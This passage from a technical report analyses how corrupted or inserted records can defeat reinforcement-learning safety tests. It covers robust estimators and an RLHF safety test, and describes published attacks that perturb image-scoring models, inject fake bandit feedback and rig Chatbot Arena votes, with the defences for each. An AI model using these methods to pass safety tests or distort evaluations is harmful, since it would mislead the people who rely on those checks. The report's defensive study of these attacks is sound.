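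Maity and Mitra then developed Robust-TD, which applies median-of-means to the rewards seen so far and uses the result in each update, or zero if the result is implausibly large. The mean squared error shrinks as data accumulate, as it does for the ordinary algorithm on clean data, except for a term of order ε that never disappears. They prove that no method can avoid such a term, because the worst-case error in the value is at least of order √ε, or order ε when squared.

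Suppose 1% of genuine rewards are 10 and the rest are 0, so the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 1. Now suppose instead that every genuine reward is 0, but an adversary with ε = 0.01 changes 1% of them to 10. The records look the same in both cases, however many there are, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.05 in one of them. The gap of 0.1 between the two averages is about √0.01 times the standard deviation in the first case.

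If rewards can't exceed 1, the same argument gives a gap of only 0.01, so the unavoidable error is of order ε instead of √ε. This matters for IS because the largest weighted return is so large. With ten false trajectories among 1,510, ε is 0.0066. Multiplying ε by the largest weight gives 6.8. Multiplying √ε by about 12.8, the largest standard deviation the weights can have in the worked example, gives 1.04. Both products exceed the whole range of possible values, so general guarantees of either kind are uninformative for this dataset, even ignoring their constants.

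Unlike in off-policy evaluation, the policy that Robust-TD evaluates generates its own data. The adversary changes only rewards, so every recorded state is genuine. The algorithm takes ε as an input and uses it to set the number of blocks and the threshold for implausible results. The theory also needs a lot of data. For 1,510 independent records with ten false ones and a 5% failure probability, the formula for the median-of-means step gives nearly 1,300 blocks, but the theorem requires at least four records per block, which is more than 1,510 records can fill.

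### Corrupted rewards and states

In newer work, the adversary can also falsify which state came next. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) uses data from a behaviour policy, as off-policy evaluation does, but its algorithm learns the best policy instead of evaluating a fixed one. The algorithm collects a large batch of records, computes a robust average for each state and action, and updates its estimates only once per batch.

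The error that remains with unlimited data is of order √ε for corrupted rewards and ε for corrupted states. Corrupted states do less damage because the algorithm's value estimates must lie in a known range, and it clips any that fall outside it. In simulations with 100 states and 40 actions, the algorithm stayed close to the right answer when the adversary changed up to 1% of the rewards to minus one million, while ordinary Q-learning did not. The user has to supply both corruption fractions.

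Earlier guarantees for this kind of learning became weaker when the data contained few examples of some state and action. Maity and Mitra (2026) remove this dependence, but their result assumes an adversary who chooses what to write and not when. The adversary can corrupt only randomly selected steps, so on average it controls the same share of rare records as of common ones. An attacker who inserts H* instead puts all its false records where genuine ones are scarcest.

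### An estimate that adapts to the unknown number

Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, found a general way to estimate a quantity without knowing ε. They start with any estimator that takes an assumed corruption fraction as input and has a known error guarantee, which holds as long as the true fraction is no higher than the assumed one. The analyst runs it for several assumed fractions. In this invented example, the guarantee gets weaker as the assumed fraction rises:

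| Assumed ε | Estimate | Guaranteed error | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 to 0.85 |
| 4% | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.28 to 0.68 |
| 2% | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.32 to 0.52 |
| 1% | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.70 to 0.80 |

The analyst starts with the highest fraction and works down as long as all the intervals so far share a point. Here the intervals for 8%, 4% and 2% share the range from 0.32 to 0.52, but the interval for 1% lies outside it. The analyst therefore stops at 2% and reports a point from the shared range, such as 0.42.

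Every interval for an assumed fraction at or above the true one contains the true value. These intervals therefore all overlap, and the analyst never stops before reaching the true fraction. This means the reported point and the true value both lie in the interval for the true fraction, so they differ by at most twice that interval's guaranteed error. Not knowing ε therefore at most doubles the guaranteed error, apart from a small loss because the analyst can try only a limited number of fractions.

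The analyst still doesn't learn ε. In the example, the lack of overlap rules out a fraction of 1% or less, but it could be 2%, 4% or 8%. If it is 8%, the true value could be as low as 0.05. The estimate of 0.42 is nearly as accurate as the circumstances allow, but nobody can say how accurate that is, and a safety test requires knowing that.

The method also requires a known error guarantee, and it can fail if both ε and the spread of the genuine data are unknown. Jain and colleagues prove this by comparing a quantity that is always 0 with one that is positive a tenth of the time. An adversary who controls slightly more than a tenth of the records can make the first look like the second. For importance-weighted returns, an evaluator who knows both policies can at least put an upper bound on the spread. But in the worked example, √ε times that bound is already above 1 when ε is about 0.6%,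 so at higher fractions the intervals would cover every possible value.

### A learner that can't adapt

In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved a seemingly opposite result about learning a policy from a fixed dataset when an adversary can inspect the records and replace any fraction ε of them. They showed that if the data don't cover every relevant state and action well, no algorithm can perform well on both clean and corrupted data without being told which it has.

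Their proof uses a choice between two options, which translates easily into doses. Suppose 1,500 patients each receive one dose. Only 15 receive the large dose, and all of them have a return of 1. The other 1,485 receive the small dose and have an average return of 0.5. There are two explanations for these records:

- Nobody changed anything, and the large dose always works.
- The large dose never works, and an adversary who controls 1% of the records changed all 15 outcomes from 0 to 1.

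A learner that finds the best policy on clean data must choose the large dose here. If the data are corrupted, that choice gives patients a return of 0 instead of the 0.5 they would have had from the small dose. A learner designed for the possibility that ε is 1% can choose the small dose, whose average return would hardly change if 15 records were false. Zhang and colleagues construct an algorithm that does this by subtracting a penalty that depends on ε from the estimated value of poorly covered decisions.

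With good coverage, the problem disappears. If half the patients had received each dose, an adversary with 1% of the records could change only 2% of the outcomes for one dose, which would shift its average by 0.02. The algorithm then needs no penalty, and it needs ε only if its regression method does.

This doesn't contradict the result of Jain and colleagues, who promise an estimate whose error is at most about twice what someone who knew ε could guarantee. When ε is 1%, even that person can guarantee nothing about the value of the large dose, because all 15 relevant records could be false. An estimate of 1 therefore satisfies the promise in both cases. If the data are clean, it is exactly right, and if they are corrupted, the promise allows an error of 1. Zhang and colleagues have a stronger requirement, which is a good decision in both cases.

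### Confidence bounds are harder than estimates

The same difference appears in much simpler problems, without states or policies. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, studied confidence intervals for the mean of a normal distribution, using n records of which up to 5% may be false. If the false fraction ε is known, the length of the best interval is of order 1/√n + ε. If it isn't, the length is of order 1/√(ln n) + 1/√(ln(1/ε)), which shrinks extremely slowly. Halving 1/√(ln n) requires raising the number of records to the fourth power, for example from 1,500 to about 5 trillion.

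This applies even if every record is genuine. Clean data from one normal distribution look almost exactly like a mixture of 5% false records and 95% genuine records with a slightly different average. The two differ only in the far tail, which contains hardly any records. For the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the match can be exact, so the interval never shrinks below a fixed length.

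Outcomes that are either 0 or 1 are closer to the returns in this report. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) gives the example of a dataset in which 10% of the outcomes are 1. The true rate could be 10%, or it could be 0 with every success false. If the analyst can't rule out ε = 10%, the interval must include both rates, so its length is at least 0.1 however many records there are. The problem is much smaller when the rate is near 0 or 1. If every recorded outcome is 0, all the genuine ones are too, so the true rate must be close to 0 whatever ε is.

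Two papers from 2026 show that this difficulty also arises with averages of many quantities at once and with weaker adversaries. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that not knowing ε has essentially no effect on how accurately those averages can be estimated, but makes confidence regions much larger, and that a broad class of efficient algorithms can't make those regions shrink to nothing. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) considers a weaker adversary, whose false records contain the same random measurement noise as genuine ones. Not knowing ε still widens the interval. If the amount of noise is also unknown, the interval can't shrink faster than n^(−1/8), so halving it takes at least 256 times as many records.

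Even the intervals designed for an unknown ε assume an upper limit on it, such as Luo and Gao's 5%. A safety test using their approach would still need the user to specify a limit.

### What this means for large importance weights

Off-policy evaluation with large weights closely resembles the example with 15 large doses. If πe always gives the large dose, each of those 15 patients has a weight of 100 and everyone else has a weight of 0. Both IS and WIS give an estimate of 1, but the true value could be 0. An evaluator who knows that ε might be 1% can conclude that the lower bound should be 0 and that the policy should therefore fail the safety test, but knowing this doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

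Zhang and colleagues also prove that a learner's unavoidable loss grows with the number of separate quantities it must estimate, because the adversary can concentrate on the quantity with the fewest records. They leave open whether the same is true of evaluating a fixed policy. The dose example already produces an error of this kind for a πe that always makes the rarest decision, but the question remains open for policies that rely less on rare decisions.

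The worked example has the same weakness if the attacker can alter outcomes. If blood sugar is always high, the attacker could change the returns from 0 to 1 in the roughly 18 genuine trajectories that have eight or more large doses. This would raise the IS estimate by about 0.68 on average. Checking the recorded doses against πb would not detect the change, because all of them would still be genuine.

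Insertion may be different when the evaluator knows πb, because the false trajectories must then be consistent with it. Suppose the attacker wants the dataset to look as if πb produced all of it, even to someone with unlimited data. The genuine records already show each dose with the right frequency in every situation, so the false records must do the same. Their average importance weight is then 1. On average, each false trajectory therefore adds at most 1 to the sum of weighted returns, instead of 1,024, because returns are at most 1. To raise the bad policy's IS estimate from 0.4 to 0.5, the attacker would have to supply a sixth of all the records.

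False trajectories are harder to detect in a small dataset. The average weight of 1,500 genuine trajectories can have a standard deviation of up to 0.33, and one copy of H* raises the average by 0.68, or about two standard deviations. With 150,000 trajectories, the standard deviation is at most 0.033, and an attacker who inserted enough trajectories to raise the estimate by 0.1 would raise the average weight by about three standard deviations or more. An evaluator with that much data could keep πb whenever the average weight is well above 1, without specifying a limit on k.

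This calculation covers only one example, and none of the theorems above turns it into a guarantee, because they treat false records as arbitrary and don't use a known πb. Like the earlier check for large weights, this check requires the true probabilities of πb.

An evaluator who can't justify any limit on k can instead calculate how many false records would change the verdict. In the previous section's WIS test with a cap of 5, the clipped weights sum to 575 and the good policy's clipped estimate is 0.6. Suppose 16 of the 1,500 trajectories were false, each with a weight of 5 and a return of 1. Removing them would lower the estimate to 0.535 and the lower bound to 0.504, so the policy would still pass. Removing 17 such trajectories would reduce the lower bound to 0.499, and the policy would fail. These bounds use the same unreliable margin as before, but a hospital that knows who can write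 to its records may find it easier to judge whether 17 could be false than to choose k in advance.

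## Can evaluations of language and image models be attacked in the same way?

Developers compare language and image models using stored prompts, outputs, scores and votes. In the terms used so far, the model is the policy, the prompt is the state, the output is the action, and the score or vote is the reward. An episode usually has a single step.

An attacker can add, delete or alter the records used to evaluate language and image models, much as in a medical dataset, but importance weights rarely amplify the damage. A new language model can answer a few thousand stored prompts cheaply and safely, whereas trying a new insulin policy on patients is dangerous. The evaluator can therefore score the new model's own answers and give every record equal weight.

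The amplification would return if the evaluator reused an older model's answers. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an answer's importance weight is the product of the two models' probability ratios for each token. If the new model were 10% more likely than the older one to produce each of 200 tokens, the weight would be 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million.

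### A safety test without importance weights

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) presents HC-RLHF, a Seldonian algorithm for language models. One co-author, Thomas, had analysed the security of Seldonian algorithms with Ozisik. HC-RLHF starts with people's judgments about pairs of answers. It trains a reward model to predict which answer people find more helpful and a cost model to predict which they find more harmful.

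Like earlier Seldonian algorithms, HC-RLHF uses separate data to choose a candidate and to test it. It trains the candidate to be as helpful as possible while a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost stays below a threshold. On the held-out prompts, the safety test then calculates

upper bound = average cost + t · s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the n costs and t comes from Student's t-test. The candidate passes if the bound is at or below the threshold. (The bound is an upper one because a high cost is bad.)

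The test uses no importance weights. Its proof assumes that each cost is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's average cost, which is true only if the candidate itself wrote the answers.

Adding k false records to n genuine ones can move an unweighted average by at most k/(n + k) of the range of scores. One of the experiments held out 4,000 prompts for the test, so a single false record could move that average by at most 0.025% of the range, and moving it by 1% would take at least 41. If every trajectory in the worked example had a weight of 1 and the clean estimate were still 0.4, the attacker would need 407 false trajectories to make the bad policy pass, instead of one with WIS or 49 with IS.

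This protection depends on the scores having a limited range, and the cost model's scores have no fixed limits. If an attacker can write scores directly into the stored results, a few extreme values can distort the test as large importance weights did. At δ = 0.1, the level in one of the experiments, a single extremely low cost raises the upper bound instead of lowering it, as one copy of H* did against the t-test. Two such costs lower the bound, and if they are extreme enough, any model passes. The evaluator can prevent this by calculating the scores from the answers or by limiting them to a fixed range. A version of the test based on Hoeffding's inequality already requires a fixed range.

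The guarantee also assumes that the held-out prompts are independent, that their average cost is roughly normally distributed, and that users will send the same mix of prompts after deployment. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption can fail, for instance if people rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. An attacker could exploit the same assumption by adding harmless prompts to the held-out set, but would need to add many.

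In 30 trials with a small language model, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe one. Even if the trials were independent, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, just under the permitted 10%. In another test of five thresholds, with one run each, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a safety test, missed the two strictest.

In all these trials, "unsafe" meant unsafe according to the cost model. If an attacker had poisoned the human judgments used to train that model, the test would produce precise but inaccurate measurements of safety.

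### Changing the model that scores the outputs

An attacker who can alter the scoring model doesn't need false records or judgments. Many evaluators download scoring models from public sites like Hugging Face. Hosseini and colleagues presented an attack at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 that slightly changes a scoring model's parameters before the evaluation begins.

Their evaluator wants to find the best of several image generators and has stored images from each. To save effort, it lets a bandit algorithm decide whose next image to score. After trying each generator once, the algorithm always picks the one with the highest value of

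average score so far + √( 2 ln t / number of its images scored so far )

where t is the total number of images scored. The second term favours generators that the algorithm has rarely tried.

In the simplest version of the attack, an image is a list of numbers and its score is a weighted sum of them. If the attacker adds a vector v to the scorer's parameters, the score of an image x changes by v·x. A requirement such as "at step 40, generator B must rank above the best generator" is therefore a linear inequality in v. The attacker looks for the shortest v that meets all the requirements by solving a quadratic program, which standard methods do efficiently. The fastest version of the attack adds a requirement only at steps where the best generator would otherwise win. For neural networks with very wide layers, the score is almost linear in small changes to the parameters, so the same method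 works approximately.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that the necessary change shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√d, under simplifying assumptions and provided that d is at least the number of generators times the number of steps. To see why, suppose each of the d numbers varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. Then an image's vector has a length of about √d, and the attacker can raise that image's score by 1 by adding the vector divided by d to the parameters. This change has a length of about 1/√d, which is 0.01 when d = 10,000, while the original parameters have a length of 1.

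In so many dimensions, the vectors of different images are nearly at right angles, so the same change shifts any other image's score by only about 0.01. The attacker can therefore adjust each stored image's score almost separately. A random change of the same length would also shift every score by only about 0.01, which helps explain why random noise had almost no effect in the experiments.

They attacked two widely used scorers. LAION's aesthetic predictor rates how attractive an image is, and ImageReward rates how well it matches its prompt. The stored data contained 100 images from each of five generators for each of 30 prompts, and the attacker changed only a small subset of each scorer's parameters. For a randomly chosen prompt, there was about an 80% chance that the attack's success rate was between 90% and 100%. On synthetic data, the success rate was 100%. (In one test it was about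 25% with no attack at all, so it probably counts the steps at which the algorithm doesn't pick the best generator, including ordinary exploration.)

Altering the scorer defeats defences that assume a limited number of false records, because every score can be slightly wrong even though every stored image is genuine. Hosseini and colleagues also attacked two bandit algorithms designed to withstand corrupted rewards, one of them set for a corruption fraction of 15%, again with a 100% success rate.

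However, the evaluator has only one file to protect, which holds the scorer's parameters. Comparing it with a trusted copy would reveal any change, unless the attacker published the original scorer.

Switching from a bandit algorithm to a plain average would not be enough. Suppose d is again 10,000, the evaluator has 100 stored images from each of two generators, and their true average scores differ by 1. Under the study's assumptions, a change to the scorer with a length of about 0.07 would cancel that difference on the stored images. The change would exploit chance features of those images, so it would remove only about 1% of the difference on newly generated ones. An evaluator who obtains the scorer first and generates the images afterwards would therefore get nearly the right answer.

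### False feedback in systems that keep learning

Recommendation systems also use bandit algorithms, but they keep collecting feedback after deployment. False records can therefore do harm in a different way, by distorting the estimates that determine which genuine records the algorithm collects next. If false ratings make a film look bad, the system stops recommending it, so viewers don't give the ratings that would correct the error.

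Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) worked out how little fake data an attacker needs to exploit this in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*. Their attacker can only add records with permitted values, as someone with fake accounts could, whereas many earlier studies let the attacker rewrite genuine feedback in every round. The attacker waits until the system has tried a rival film a set number of times, then adds enough of the lowest ratings to push the rival's average well below that of the film it wants to promote. The bonus for rarely tried films grows so slowly that the system may not try the rival again for an exponentially long time.

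They simulated ten films with ratings of 0 or 1 and promoted the least popular. Over a million rounds, the algorithm chose that film 99.68% of the time. The waiting period explains nearly all of the remaining 0.32%, since their settings require 346 tries of each of the nine rivals, or about 3,100 rounds. When they added the same number of false ratings at random times, the algorithm chose the film only 0.02% of the time. The attack therefore depends heavily on timing, unlike an attack on IS or WIS.

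The number of false ratings needed grows only in proportion to ln T, where T is the number of rounds. Splitting the false ratings into batches of at most ten, with pauses in between, worked just as well. But if genuine ratings keep arriving for films that the system doesn't recommend, they dilute the false ones, and the number needed may grow in proportion to T.

The guarantee also fails if the promoted film's true average is too close to the lowest permitted rating, because the attacker can't push the rivals' averages clearly below the promoted film's. The later attack on starting logs by Zeng and colleagues covers this case by using about two-thirds of its false records to praise the promoted film. The number of records needed to raise that film's average by x is proportional to x, while the number needed to suppress the rivals is proportional to 1/x². The total is smallest when the first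 number is twice the second, so two-thirds of the records go to praise.

The number of false ratings needed in this case is of order T^(2/3) · (m ln T)^(1/3) for m options and T rounds. This grows more slowly than T but can still be large. For ten films and a million rounds, with the experiment's settings, the leading term of the formula is about 124,000 false ratings. The genuine starting log held only 50 ratings, five per film, so anyone who looked at the log would notice the additions. Both studies assume a system that trusts every record, and they leave filtering and auditing to future work.

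### Votes on a leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site ranks the models with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each of them a score s and assumes that

Pr(A beats B) = e^(s_A) / ( e^(s_A) + e^(s_B) )

It then chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most likely.

Each vote pulls on the scores in this fit with a strength of at most 1, so no single vote can dominate the way a trajectory with a weight of 1,024 does. If the scores give A a 90% chance of beating B, a win pulls A's score up with a strength of 0.1 and a loss pulls it down with a strength of 0.9. A handful of votes can still change the order of the top models if they are almost tied.

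Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for small sets of votes whose removal changes which model ranks first. Much like Lobo and colleagues, they gave each vote an influence score, in this case for its effect on the gap between two models. They then removed the most influential votes and refitted all the models' scores to confirm that the order changed. The search is approximate, so smaller sets might exist.

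| Leaderboard | Who judged | Votes removed | Total votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 | 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 | 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

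The two votes in the first row were losses of one version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without them, it moved from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. Someone who relied on the wrong order would have lost very little, unlike someone who adopted a harmful treatment. Huang and colleagues think that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert judges and carefully designed questions. Another possible reason is that it compares only six models, so the gaps between neighbours may be wider.

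Anyone can add votes, but removing them requires access to the database. The main obstacle for an attacker is that the models are anonymous, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that they are easy to identify. With well-chosen prompts, a simple classifier that counts words could tell with over 95% accuracy whether a given model had written an answer. The attacker votes for its own model whenever that model appears and otherwise abstains. In simulations based on past votes, 696 votes moved the second-placed model to first place, and 3,127 did the same for the fifth-placed one. Because the site chooses which models answer each prompt, the attacker had to enter about 45,000 prompts to cast those 696 votes.

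An attacker can avoid most of that waste by voting on every pair it sees. All the scores are fitted together, so a vote for C against B also lowers B relative to a model that wasn't in the pair. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker that identifies both models, calculates the effect of each possible vote, and casts the one that most helps its own model catch up with the model directly above it. Adding a few hundred votes to about 1.7 million past ones was enough to improve a model's rank. An attacker that can't see the past votes can approximate the effects from the published scores.

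Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Fewer than 2,000 manipulated votes, or under 2% of the total, were enough to raise a model two or three places, and up to 10,000 raised some models by as many as 20 places. The number of manipulated votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. At 2%, an attacker would need about 100,000 votes on LMArena's text leaderboard, which has more than five million. A large dataset gives better protection here than in the IS test with Hoeffding's inequality, where the share of false records needed fell as the dataset grew.

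An attacker can also manipulate the ranking while voting honestly for the better answer, by entering prompts only in a language that suits the model they want to promote. In one simulation, Hungarian prompts raised Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th. An attacker who can submit models can instead add copies of a model that the favoured model beats more often than its rivals do. Adding ten copies raised one model from 19th place to 4th, and combining copies with selected prompts raised one by 45 places.

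These attacks change the dataset's coverage so that some prompts or opponents count far more than they would in normal use. A limit on the number of false records does not help against them, because every vote reflects a real preference. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. They also tested a version of the ranking that gives more weight to wins by strong models. With this version, the largest gain from adding copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average possible gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

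All these results come from simulations on past votes rather than attacks on a live site. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking, according to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. It already had bot protection, limits on how fast users could vote and checks for malicious users, and it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA tests. These measures make it harder for outsiders to add hundreds of votes, but they wouldn't stop someone with database access from deleting two votes.
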